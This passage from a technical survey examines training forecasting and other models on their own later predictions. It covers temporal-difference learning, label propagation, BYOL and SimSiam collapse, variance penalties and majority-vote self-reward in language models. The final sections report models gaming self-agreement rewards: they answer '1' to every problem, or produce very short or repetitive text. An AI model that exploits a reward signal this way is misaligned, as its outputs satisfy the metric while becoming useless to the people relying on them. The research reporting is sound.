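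*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves a general version. Its main example is a row of n states in which each step moves the process to a neighbouring state or leaves it where it is. The process lingers near the two ends and in the middle, and one task is to estimate the chance that it reaches the far end before the near end. If it starts next to the near end, this chance shrinks exponentially as n grows. Direct estimation needs a number of histories proportional to one over the chance, and the histories can be exponentially long. Temporal-difference estimation reaches a given relative accuracy with a number of observed steps that grows no faster than n³. If the row grows from 80 to 100 states, n³ roughly doubles, while the paper's lower bound on the waiting time from the middle rises about elevenfold.

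The method works because no single step is rare. The chance of moving to a given neighbour is at least 13%, however long the row is, so a moderate amount of data is enough to estimate it.

The data must also contain steps that start from every state, including those next to the event. The theorem requires each state to receive at least some fixed fraction of an equal share of the starts. In the experiments, the shares were exactly equal. With 80 states and about five million observed steps, about 65,000 steps began next to the far end, and more than 8,000 of those reached it. The event is therefore common in the data, and the last link is one of the best observed, even though a process that starts far away rarely reaches the event.

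Cheng and Weare also tried choosing starting points in proportion to how often the process visits each state when left to run. The error then grew exponentially with n, and at n = 80 the method usually failed to give any estimate. An archive of ordinary forecasting questions is probably closer to this case, with many quiet months and few in which a bank was about to fail. Developers could add more questions from such months, but they should select them by how close the event seemed at the time. Selecting banks because they later failed would bias the last link upward.

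The theorem does not help with rare events that have no intermediate stages, such as an earthquake that strikes without measurable warning, because a forecaster has no sequence of more likely steps to learn from. One-step targets are also not always best. In a slower version of the row with 40 states, targets about 30 steps ahead gave the lowest error. Cheng and Weare solve the equations exactly, and they warn that standard step-by-step updates converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. A language model learns by such updates, so it could have enough data and still need an impractical amount of training.

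### Spreading a few labels over a graph

A more explicit threshold comes from graph-based learning, which links similar data points and uses known labels on a few of them to infer the rest. The standard method, Laplace learning, fixes the labelled points at their labels and gives every other point a weighted average of its neighbours' values. This minimises the squared differences between linked points, much as a consistency loss does when gradients flow into both forecasts. A survey by Calder and Drenska (2024), *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian*, explains that when each value is the average of those around it, the values along a random walk form a martingale, meaning they have no predictable trend.

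Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, ask what share β of the points must have labels. They scatter points at random over a region, scaled to be one unit wide, and link those within a distance of about ε. The solution is nearly constant, with sharp spikes at the labelled points, if β is far below ε², while the labels spread smoothly to the points around them if β is far above ε². For ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0025, or about one label per 400 points.

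A random walk explains the threshold. Start at an unlabelled point and keep stepping to a random neighbour until the walk reaches a label. The value at the starting point equals the average label that such walks reach. A walk needs about 1/β steps to find a label. Because random steps partly cancel, k steps of length ε cover a distance of only about ε√k, so the label is typically about ε/√β away. For ε = 0.05, this gives:

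| Share of points with labels | Steps to reach a label | Typical distance, in widths of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

In the last row, the walk can cross the whole region many times before it reaches a label, so which label it reaches barely depends on where it started. Every unlabelled point therefore gets nearly the same value, an average of all the labels. In a forecasting model, this would be hedged collapse near the base rate. The theorems describe how the threshold scales as ε shrinks but omit the constants, so one in 400 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

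The labels can all be at the edge of the region. If they lie only in a strip of width δ ≤ ε along that edge, βδ must be far greater than ε², where β is now the share of points in the strip that have labels. With δ and ε both at 0.05, well over 5% of the points in the strip need labels. The strip contains only a small part of the data, so the share of all points that need labels is of the same order as before. Outcomes at the end of a forecast chain resemble these edge labels.

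Below the threshold, the labels may still contain usable information. *Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) classified handwritten digits using one labelled image for each of the ten digits. Laplace learning got only 16% right. Subtracting the nearly constant background from its values before choosing the digit raised accuracy to 85.9%. The values still differed slightly between digits, but a large shared error had hidden those differences.

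Their own method, Poisson learning, avoids this error from the start. It treats each labelled point as a source that sends out its label minus the average label, so only the differences spread. A forecasting version might restore discrimination, but its values would be centred on zero and would not be probabilities. Developers would still need outcomes to determine which value corresponds to 30%.

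These papers are about images and abstract points, so applying them to forecasts is an inference. The main problem is that their graphs are undirected, so a random walk can go back the way it came. A chain of forecasts moves only forward in time, and a question with a fixed closing date reaches its outcome after a known number of links. A walk along that chain therefore can't take 10,000 steps unless the chain has that many links. The analogy fits better when gradients flow into both the earlier and the later forecast, or when a model ignores dates and treats recurring situations alike.

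These theorems also assume exact labels, whereas a single outcome is only noisy evidence about a probability, so forecasting may need more of them. Calder and Drenska add that even above the threshold, a well-behaved solution can still be wrong. The necessary fraction therefore still has to be measured in language models, rather than taken from the one-in-400 figure.

### How bias builds up along the chain

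Sampling error shrinks as developers collect more questions, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose every update leaves a forecast too high by b relative to its target, and each link has a probability q of ending in an outcome. If it doesn't, the target is another forecast with the same total bias B. Then

B = b + (1 − q)B, which gives B = b/q.

If one link in ten ends in an outcome (q = 0.1) and each link adds one percentage point of bias (b = 0.01), the total bias is ten points, because a forecast is on average ten links from an outcome. If only one link in 50 ends in an outcome, the same bias per link adds up to 50 points. The formula is an approximation, since a probability near 100% cannot rise much further.

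The same arithmetic applies in reinforcement learning. Cheikhi and Russo point out that a constant chance of ending, 1 − γ, is equivalent to a discount of γ. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives a bound in which accumulated error grows with 1/(1 − γ). If each target is h steps ahead, the factor falls to 1/(1 − γʰ). For q = 0.1, γ is 0.9, and targets five steps ahead reduce the factor from 10 to about 2.4. If the longer link adds no more bias than a short one, the total bias falls from ten points to about 2.4.

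Random errors accumulate more slowly than a constant bias because some of them cancel. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that if errors on different links are nearly independent, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of links. Over 25 links, random errors of one point each typically add up to five points, while a constant bias of one point per link adds up to 25.

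*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this accumulation. In a simulated task, as the sequence of states grew from 256 to 4,096, performance fell faster with one-step targets than with 64-step targets. On harder robot tasks, longer targets helped, but making the models up to 35 times larger did not solve the problem. These systems also had to choose actions, and picking the action with the highest estimate tends to favour overestimates. A model that only forecasts may therefore accumulate less bias.

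Longer targets should also have fewer drawbacks for a forecaster than in control. In control, they depend on more of the recorded actions, which may be worse than those the trained system would choose, and Xu and colleagues treat this as a further source of bias. A forecaster of outside events takes no actions, so its main problems are noisier targets and a longer wait. Maystre and colleagues offer a compromise in which each target is an average of all the later forecasts and the outcome, weighted according to a parameter λ. At λ = 0, the target is the next forecast, and at λ = 1 it is the outcome. At λ = 0.9, a forecast made ten links before the last one has a target that is about 35% outcome.

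Arun distinguishes errors that enter a chain once from those that enter at every link. If a model lacks the information to forecast the election well, the error enters once, at the October forecast. An optimistic bias about the election itself also enters once. But if the model predicts that each of its later answers will be too optimistic, it adds a distortion at every link.

How quickly this kind of distortion grows depends on the scoring rule. Arun imagines a model that maximises its expected reward plus a bonus proportional to the probability p it reports, and states that the bias then grows linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the log score. (The log score rewards a forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.) The difference follows from a short calculation. Let m be the average answer that the model expects at the next link, and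 let the bonus be a·p. The report that maximises the total satisfies

- p = m + a/2 under the Brier score
- p = m + a·p(1 − p) under the log score.

Under the Brier score, the probability p rises by the same amount at each link. Under the log score, the increase is roughly proportional to p while p is small, so a low probability grows by a roughly constant percentage per link. The table starts from a correct probability of 1%. The bonus is larger in the log-score column, so the columns can be compared only by their pattern of growth.

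| Links from the outcome | Brier score, a = 0.02 | Log score, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct probability) | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 8% |
| 20 | 21% | 43% |

The growth stops being exponential near 100%, because the factor 1 − p shrinks the additions. But for rare events, it can raise a very small probability to 50% within about 20 links.

Arun expects training to counteract the distortion, because each biased answer differs from the one that follows it and loses reward. Bias can grow more over a longer chain, but training also has more errors to correct. This is plausible for the links between forecasts. In the Brier column, the forecasts fall by one point per link without any news, so the drift is visible before the event resolves. An error on the last link shows up only in outcomes, and many outcomes are needed to distinguish a probability of 2% from one of 1%.

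### When outcomes on the last link are enough

Outcomes on the last link can anchor the whole chain if developers have enough of them for each kind of situation that comes just before an outcome, and if the bias summed over all the links stays tolerable. If each link adds half a point of bias and developers can tolerate an error of five points, the chain can have at most ten links, so monthly links would reach ten months ahead. A ten-year question would need yearly links, because 120 monthly ones could add 60 points. With longer links, developers wait longer for each target, unless they replay past questions with the news that was available at the time.

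Nobody can yet observe the last link for a question that closes in 2036, so developers can only use outcomes from other questions, such as those that closed this month. These outcomes help if the model treats the final month of the 2036 question like that of questions that have already closed. Self-generated targets can then pass the information back from 2036 to today, along with any error that arises if the resemblance is misleading.

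Without such sharing, even many outcomes for other questions do not help with the longer one. Suppose a training set contains 900 weather questions with outcomes and 100 treaty questions without any. Nine in ten questions have an outcome, far more than one in 400. But if the model stores the two kinds of forecast separately, no outcome appears in any equation about treaties, and the treaty forecasts can still be any constant. A few resolved treaty questions would do more to correct this than thousands more weather outcomes. Weather outcomes could affect the treaty forecasts only through features the model uses for both, such as how it turns strong or weak evidence into a probability. That might improve calibration, but it would not teach the model which treaties countries are likely to sign.

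## Experiments in image and control learning: networks trained to predict their own outputs

Since 2020, researchers have trained image networks without labels, on targets that the networks produce themselves. A constant output also solves this task perfectly, yet many of these networks instead learn to describe images well. The original experiments removed one part of the method at a time, so their results show which parts prevent a constant output.

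These networks produce representations instead of forecasts. A representation is a list of numbers describing an image, and it is good if a simple classifier can use it to identify what the image contains. To test this, researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its representations of labelled images. Many of the results below come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing is 0.1% accurate.

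### BYOL: a slowly moving target

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced a method known as BYOL. It uses an online network, which learns by gradient descent, and a target network, which follows it slowly. Each training step works as follows:

1. Make two altered versions of one image, called views, by cropping it at random, flipping it and changing its colours.
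2. Pass one view through the online network to get a vector. A small extra network, the predictor, turns this vector into a guess at the target network's output for the other view.
3. Pass the other view through the target network, which has no predictor.
4. Scale the guess and the target to length 1 and measure the squared distance between them. Update the online network and the predictor to reduce it, with a stop-gradient on the target.
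5. Move the target network's weights ξ slightly toward the online network's weights θ, using ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ. With τ = 0.99, they move 1% of the way.

The squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(guess, target), where the cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way. If both networks map every image to the same vector and the predictor leaves it unchanged, the cosine is always 1 and the loss is zero. Similarly, a model that answers 50% to every question in every month always agrees with its own later predictions.

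The method grew out of an odd result. Grill and colleagues trained a network to predict the outputs of a second network whose weights were random and never changed. Representations from the random network gave an accuracy of only 1.4%, but the network that learned to predict them reached 18.8%. Even a meaningless target had taught it something, presumably because it had to find what two views of an image have in common. Grill and colleagues reasoned that the improved network could then provide better targets, and so on. BYOL does this continuously. It reached 74.3% after full training, and 72.5% in the shorter runs that they used to test its parts:

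| Target network | Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| random, never updated | yes | 18.8% |
| moving average, τ = 0.999 | yes | 69.8% |
| moving average, τ = 0.99 | yes | 72.5% |
| moving average, τ = 0.9 | yes | 68.4% |
| exact copy of the online network at every step | yes | 0.3% |
| moving average | no | 0.2% |
| exact copy | no | 0.1% |

The version with a moving average and no predictor closely resembles an older method, Mean Teacher, which also trains a network to agree with its own moving average but adds a classification loss on a few labelled examples. Those labels have the same role as resolved outcomes in a forecast chain. Mean Teacher works with them, whereas Grill and colleagues' unlabelled version collapsed. This comparison suggests that the labels prevent collapse, but it is not a controlled test because the two methods differ in other details as well.

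An exact copy of the network can serve as the target if the predictor is good enough. Without a moving average, Grill and colleagues reached 52.5% accuracy by recalculating the best linear predictor for each batch of images, and 66.5% by raising the predictor's learning rate instead. They concluded that the moving average may help mainly by changing the target slowly enough for the predictor to keep up.

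### SimSiam: removing the stop-gradient

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, dropped the moving average. In their method, SimSiam, both views go through the same network, with a predictor on one side and a stop-gradient on the other. The loss is the negative cosine similarity of the two outputs, so its minimum is −1. After 100 passes through the data, SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy.

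Removing the stop-gradient and changing nothing else made the loss fall quickly to −1, and accuracy was 0.1%. Every output feature had a standard deviation of zero across images, meaning the network gave every image the same output. With the stop-gradient, the standard deviation stayed near 1/√2048, or about 0.022, which is the value for unit-length vectors of 2,048 numbers scattered evenly in all directions.

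Chen and He measured the spread because an accuracy of 0.1% does not by itself prove collapse. A network whose training diverges can score just as badly. For example, when the predictor was frozen at random weights, accuracy was 1.5%, the loss stayed high and training never converged. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the statistics of the current batch, cut accuracy to 34.6% without causing collapse.

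The stop-gradient did not help without the predictor, and accuracy was again 0.1%. SimSiam averages two losses, each of which moves one view toward the other when there is no predictor. Together they give half the gradient of the plain distance between the views, so the stop-gradient only halves the step. Training in one direction also failed without a predictor, because a random crop is as likely to be the target as the input. Over many steps, the crops therefore move toward one another.

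Developers of a forecasting model would make the same mistake if they trained August's forecast toward September's and also September's toward August's, with a stop-gradient each time. Temporal-difference training avoids this unless the model's forecasts don't depend on the date, as in the polling example. In that case, the same situation can come earlier in one chain and later in another.

### Why a fast predictor keeps representations apart

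Grill and colleagues proposed an explanation based on variance. With the best possible predictor, the remaining loss is the part of the target's variance that the online network's output does not explain. Discarding information from that output cannot reduce this loss. Making the target constant would reduce it to zero, but the stop-gradient blocks that update. When gradients flow into both the prediction and its target, the same variance term makes forecasts shrink.

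Tang, Guo and colleagues proved a version of this idea in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An environment moves from state x to state y. A table Φ gives each state k numbers, called features, and a predictor P predicts the features of y from those of x. The loss is the squared error. They assume that P is always the best linear predictor for the current features, and that a stop-gradient treats the features of y as constants. Under these assumptions, ΦᵀΦ never changes during training. This matrix records the size of each feature across states and the angles between features, so two features that start out different can never merge.

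The proof relies on P being optimal, which makes its prediction error uncorrelated with every feature. If it were correlated with one, changing P could reduce the error further. The update to Φ is this error multiplied by Pᵀ, so it is at right angles to the features and can rotate them but not shrink them. Tang and colleagues checked this on 100 randomly generated environments with two features each. When they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor, the features began to line up with each other.

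The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, and in their experiments with ordinary steps the features partly collapsed. It also protects much less when there is only one feature, as in a forecast. In the polling example, if the single feature starts at 0.7 when the challenger leads and 0.3 when the challenger trails, the theorem keeps the sum of the squares at 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. But Tang and colleagues also show that, in environments like this one, training turns the features toward the patterns that persist best from one step to the next, and no pattern persists better than a constant. Both values therefore end at about 0.54, so the feature keeps its size but no longer indicates who leads. With several features at right angles, at most one can be constant across states, so the others must still tell states apart.

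Tang and colleagues add that temporal-difference learning of values receives real rewards from the environment, whereas self-prediction of features is not tied to anything concrete. In practice, control systems usually combine the two. In *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues, 2020), an agent learned 30 navigation and puzzle tasks in simulated 3D environments. One part of the agent predicted learned descriptions of future observations, while the network producing those descriptions learned to predict the agent's internal state. The system did not collapse. Adding a fixed random target, which rules out collapse, did not change its scores, and using only random targets lowered them. But rewards trained the agent's internal state throughout, so these results do not show that self-prediction would have been stable alone.

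### Collapse that comes late

Agreement between a network's outputs can improve its accuracy for a while and then destroy it. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model represents each training example and each class label as a point in space, with no network. During training, gradients flow both ways, moving every example toward its label and every label toward its examples.

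If each example belongs clearly to one class, the classes never affect each other. Each label settles near the average starting position of its examples, and different labels stay apart. Now suppose that a share r of the examples are ambiguous and get pulled toward every label. They come to rest at v̄, the midpoint of all the labels. A label's resting point v is the average of its examples, which gives

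v = (1 − r)v + r·v̄.

For any r above zero, the only solution is v = v̄, so all the labels end up at the same point. Clear examples approach their labels at some rate γ, while the labels approach each other at a rate of about γr. If 5% of examples are ambiguous, collapse is therefore about 20 times slower than learning. Yao and colleagues saw this pattern in real networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly, then fell, while the loss kept going down.

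Yao and colleagues then added a predictor-like layer that both sides share. They prove that full collapse is still the only resting point without a stop-gradient whenever r is above zero. Adding a stop-gradient creates other resting points where the labels stay apart. On the handwritten digits, the smallest distance between two labels levelled off instead of shrinking toward zero, and accuracy stayed high. They caution that random variation in training can still make an occasional long run collapse, and that their model leaves out common training methods such as momentum and weight decay.

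In forecasting, the evidence is usually ambiguous. If August's evidence is compatible with both good and bad news in September, the single August forecast pulls the two possible September forecasts together, as an ambiguous example does with two labels. Collapse under gradients in both directions should come quickly if most questions are like this, but if few are, a short trial could end before the decline and look like a success.

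### A constant remains a perfect solution

A stop-gradient changes the path of training, but a constant output still minimizes the loss. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (Hong, 2026) proves this for a network that reads an image patch by patch and predicts the vector it will assign to the next patch. If the network assigns every patch the same nonzero vector c and always predicts c, every cosine is 1 and the loss is −1, the lowest possible value. The stop-gradient affects only the gradient, so it does not change this value.

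Hong also trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). One variant had no stop-gradient, and in another the target was the current patch, which the network can copy. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the patch descriptions vary, and accuracy is that of a linear classifier on the network's best layer.

| Data | Training | Loss | Effective rank | Accuracy |
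|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | next patch, stop-gradient | −0.926 | 17.1 | 87.3% |
| MNIST | next patch, no stop-gradient | −1.000 | 4.0 | 60.0% |
| MNIST | current patch, stop-gradient | −1.000 | 14.6 | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | next patch, stop-gradient | −0.958 | 21.0 | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | next patch, no stop-gradient | −1.000 | 2.1 | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | current patch, stop-gradient | −1.000 | 18.1 | 31.2% |

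On MNIST, the network with the worst loss had by far the best accuracy. Copying the current patch gave a perfect loss and low accuracy even though the descriptions stayed varied, so a check for constant outputs would have missed that failure. On CIFAR-10, accuracy did not fall when the rank fell. But a classifier working directly on the pixels reached 32.1% accuracy, so none of the networks had learned much that collapse could destroy. Hong ran each version only once.

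### Penalties that force outputs to vary

Instead of relying on the path of training, developers can penalise constant outputs directly. The best-known method of this kind is *VICReg* (2021). Its loss adds three terms: the squared distance between the representations of two views, a variance penalty and a covariance penalty. For a batch of images, the variance penalty is the average over features of

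max(0, 1 − √(variance + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant. A feature with the same value for every image has a penalty of almost 1, and a feature with a standard deviation of at least 1 has none. Variance alone would not be enough, because every feature could be a copy of one that varies. The covariance penalty prevents this by pushing the correlations between features toward zero. VICReg needs no stop-gradient, since shrinking the differences between images now raises the loss.

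Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, treat predictors and variance penalties as substitutes for the same term in a standard lower bound on mutual information. Mutual information here measures how much one view's representation reveals about the other's. The bound has one term that rewards agreement between views of the same image and a second that penalises agreement between views of different images. BYOL and SimSiam leave out the second term, and Sabby and colleagues argue that the predictor approximates its effect. VICReg's penalties approximate it explicitly. Sabby and colleagues also argue that alternating updates improve the bound, but acknowledge that this argument relies on assumptions that deep networks meet only approximately.

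More recent penalties control the whole distribution of outputs. *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced SIGReg, which pushes representations toward a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in every direction. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and compares each projection with a standard bell curve. It needs no stop-gradient or target network. LeWorldModel, which learns from raw pixels to predict what happens next in control tasks, has since used SIGReg as its only protection against collapse, according to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026).

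But SIGReg can miss partial collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) took batches of 256 vectors with 64 numbers each, confined them to 32 dimensions and optimised them to pass SIGReg's test, which 90% did. Their penalty, PolarReg, controls the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them separately, and it rejected all of those batches. On ImageNet, PolarReg matched LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 percentage points higher.

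Collapse has been harder to prevent in text. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained a text network to predict its own representations of missing words, using a predictor, a stop-gradient and a slowly averaged target network. It collapsed in all five runs, each with a different sample of text, while a similar image network did not. They attribute the collapse to the many words that can fill a gap, which let the network lower its loss by giving them all similar representations. They also show that SIGReg does not guarantee that collapse is prevented, because it constrains how outputs vary overall and not how they depend on the context. Their comparison is small, with 100,000 sentences and 100,000 images, but it shows that BYOL's components do not always prevent collapse when the target is uncertain.

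### How far the parallel with forecasting goes

A forecasting model trained to agree with its own later predictions can also minimize its loss by giving the same forecast for every question, so developers cannot detect collapse from the loss. They have to check how widely the forecasts vary between questions, much as Chen and He examined their networks' outputs. Whether the model collapses also depends on the training dynamics, as it did for those networks.

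The specific protection in BYOL and SimSiam transfers less well to forecasting because it needs a predictor between the output and its target. If developers put a predictor between the August and September answers, the August answer could be any code for the September forecast. For example, the model might output 50% and the predictor might learn to turn that into 80%. The real August forecast would then be the predictor's 80%, which would be compared directly with its target, with no further predictor in between.

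Forecasts have one advantage over representations as prediction targets, because an average of probabilities is itself a meaningful probability. Dinh and Vo's text network must predict an average of the representations of all the words that could fill a gap, and that average may not correspond to any sensible word. For forecasts, the martingale condition requires the current forecast to equal the average of the possible next ones. A model that is uncertain about its next forecast can therefore still give a correct answer, as long as training cannot remove the uncertainty by making September's forecasts alike.

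The greatest difference between learning image representations and forecasting is what counts as success. A representation only has to preserve differences between images. If a network reversed the sign of every number it produced, a linear classifier could reverse its weights and be just as accurate. A forecast can't be changed this way, because 10% and 90% mean different things. BYOL's accuracy of 74.3% came from a classifier trained on labels, and the labels gave the representations their meaning. Learning to predict random targets improved the image representation, but a model that learned to predict random probabilities would make worthless forecasts.

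For the same reason, a variance penalty would remove the constant without making forecasts true. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes", and developers penalise a model unless its forecasts have a standard deviation of at least 0.4 across questions. The model could give 90% to every question with an even number of letters and 10% to the rest, and repeat those answers every month. If half the questions fall in each group and 30% resolve "yes" in both, the results are:

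| Forecasts | Consistency loss | Variance penalty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 0 | above 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10%, by number of letters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

The penalty has made the forecasts worse than the constant forecast. A real model would probably use a more natural feature than the number of letters, such as the topic, and topics differ in their base rates. But the loss wouldn't determine which topics should get the high forecasts.

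Developers also need outcomes to choose the right amount of variation. VICReg's threshold of 1 is harmless because the scale of a representation is arbitrary. For a calibrated forecaster, however, the variance of forecasts across questions equals their discrimination, so the correct spread depends on how predictable the questions are. For a set of fair coin tosses, the correct spread is zero. Das and Chaudhari argue that a single fixed distribution is too strict even for images, because ambiguous images naturally get shorter vectors than clear ones.

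Self-prediction could be more useful when applied to a model's internal representations than to the probabilities it calculates from them. A final layer trained on resolved outcomes would then turn those representations into forecasts, much as a classifier trained on labels does for images. Results from BYOL give some idea of how far this could reduce the number of outcomes needed. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, the BYOL network reached 53.2% accuracy, against 25.4% for a network trained on those labels alone. With 10% of the labels, the figures were 68.8% and 56.4%. The reduction could be smaller for forecasts, since outcomes are much noisier than image labels.

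## Experiments on language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on maths problems without using the correct answers, by rewarding each model for agreeing with itself. These experiments resemble forecasting more closely than the image experiments do, because a maths answer, like a forecast and unlike an image representation, is itself right or wrong. The researchers also know the correct answers, so they can track agreement and accuracy separately.

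The best-studied reward is a majority vote. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample several solutions to a problem from the model, for example 32.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely.

The label is similar to a self-generated target, except that it is generated at the same time as the answers it is used to grade. The update treats the label as fixed, as if a stop-gradient had been applied to it.

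### Why majority votes lead to certainty

Let p be the probability that a solution ends in the majority answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what p would become if training continued with this label until it could gain nothing more. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards for answers that a program can check.) The new probability is

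p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before the update. Suppose β is 1 and 40% of the solutions to some problem end in the answer 12, with the rest scattered over other answers. After one update, p is 0.4 × 2.718 / (0.4 × 2.718 + 0.6) = 0.64. Further updates raise it to 83%, 93%, 97% and 99%. Each one multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not 12 is correct.

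Real training takes only a small step toward p′ before sampling new solutions, so it approaches certainty more slowly. The proof by He and colleagues that p reaches 1 assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) comes to the same conclusion about whichever answer the model initially assigns the highest probability.

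Certainty is appropriate in mathematics, where the correct answer has a probability of 1, but it would make forecasts worse even when the majority picks the more likely outcome. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and a model answers "yes" in 60% of its samples. Majority-vote training would push this to 100% and worsen the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40. Training an August forecast toward a September forecast of 60% would leave it at 60%. Majority voting is a harsher test than training a chain of forecasts because it rounds every target to a single answer.

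### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. They then tested it on problems from three mathematics competitions. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on correct answers in all three. With more majority-vote training, the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

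The researchers tried to prevent the decline by varying the randomness of the sampling, the batch size, the strength of the penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the choices that had made training most stable, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Rewards for confidence failed in other ways. When He and colleagues rewarded the model for the total probability of its solution, the solutions became very short, because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low average uncertainty per token led to repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

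Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a similar set of 17,398 problems until it collapsed. Its accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. When it collapsed, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour. After 1,200 steps, it answered every problem with "1", surrounded by incoherent text. The training included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its strength was only 0.001, too weak to prevent the collapse.

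The formula for p predicts certainty about each problem separately, so answers could still differ between problems. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't require them to differ. A model that always answers "1" has fully undergone confident collapse. It agrees with itself perfectly on both old and new problems, and always giving the same answer can be easier to learn than mathematics.

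How soon a model collapses depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems each and found that majority-vote rewards helped only those with extra mathematical pretraining. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at first on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. In a comparison by He and colleagues, seven models trained under settings chosen to speed up collapse lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers.

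The early gains don't necessarily mean that a model has learned to solve anything new. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its solutions instead of using a majority vote. On 22 problems, training strengthened the answer that the model already preferred, right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two others, and from right to wrong on one. Strengthening existing preferences can by itself raise test scores considerably, because a model that solved a problem in 60% of attempts may learn to solve it every time.

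However, training on one problem can change the answer to another. In a further test, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions. Its answers to two other problems nevertheless changed from wrong to right. These were favourable cases, since they were the two whose answers had also become right when the model trained on them directly.

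### Small training sets and other protections

The model did not collapse when the training set was small. He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Accuracy stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. None of the 32-problem runs collapsed, and all of the 512-problem runs did.

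Shafayat et al. offer an explanation based on their own runs with a set of 30 competition problems. The model soon settles on one answer to each problem, so all its solutions earn the same reward. Training then no longer favors any solution over another, and the weights stop changing. With a large set, the solutions to some problems still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards a habit that produces agreement on every problem. He et al. found that the model moved less far from its starting point on 32 problems than on 512, but only by a factor of about two, which seems small for such different results.

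Developers of forecasting models could not rely on this protection for long. Training on a few dozen questions might sharpen what a model already knows, but a model that has stopped changing can't learn from later forecasts.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three protections for larger sets:

- Stopping early. A validation set of 1% of the problems, about 170 with known answers, was enough to find the step at which accuracy peaked.
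- Fixing the labels in advance. They took majority votes from the original model and never updated them, which made training much more stable at a similar level of accuracy.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems. Collapse did not appear within three passes through the data.

Early stopping uses true answers only to decide when to end training. A forecasting team could use resolved questions the same way, and would need far fewer of them than it would to train on outcomes. But early stopping only preserves the best model that self-agreement has produced, and further improvement needs another source of information.

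*Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased versions of each problem. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the majority answer stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. The method makes it harder for a model to gain reward from a quirk of one wording, but its answers would still match if it answered "1" to both versions.

### When wrong labels cancel out

Majority voting works very well at first, which is surprising if it only strengthens existing preferences. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that looking at one problem at a time is misleading, because each update adds up the gradients of a whole batch. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a problem came from that problem's own gradient, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch.

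A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel across a batch, as they do along a forecast chain. If the batch grows from 16 problems to 256 and the proportion of wrong labels stays the same, the combined effect of these errors grows only fourfold, while the effect of correct labels, which share a direction, can grow up to 16-fold.

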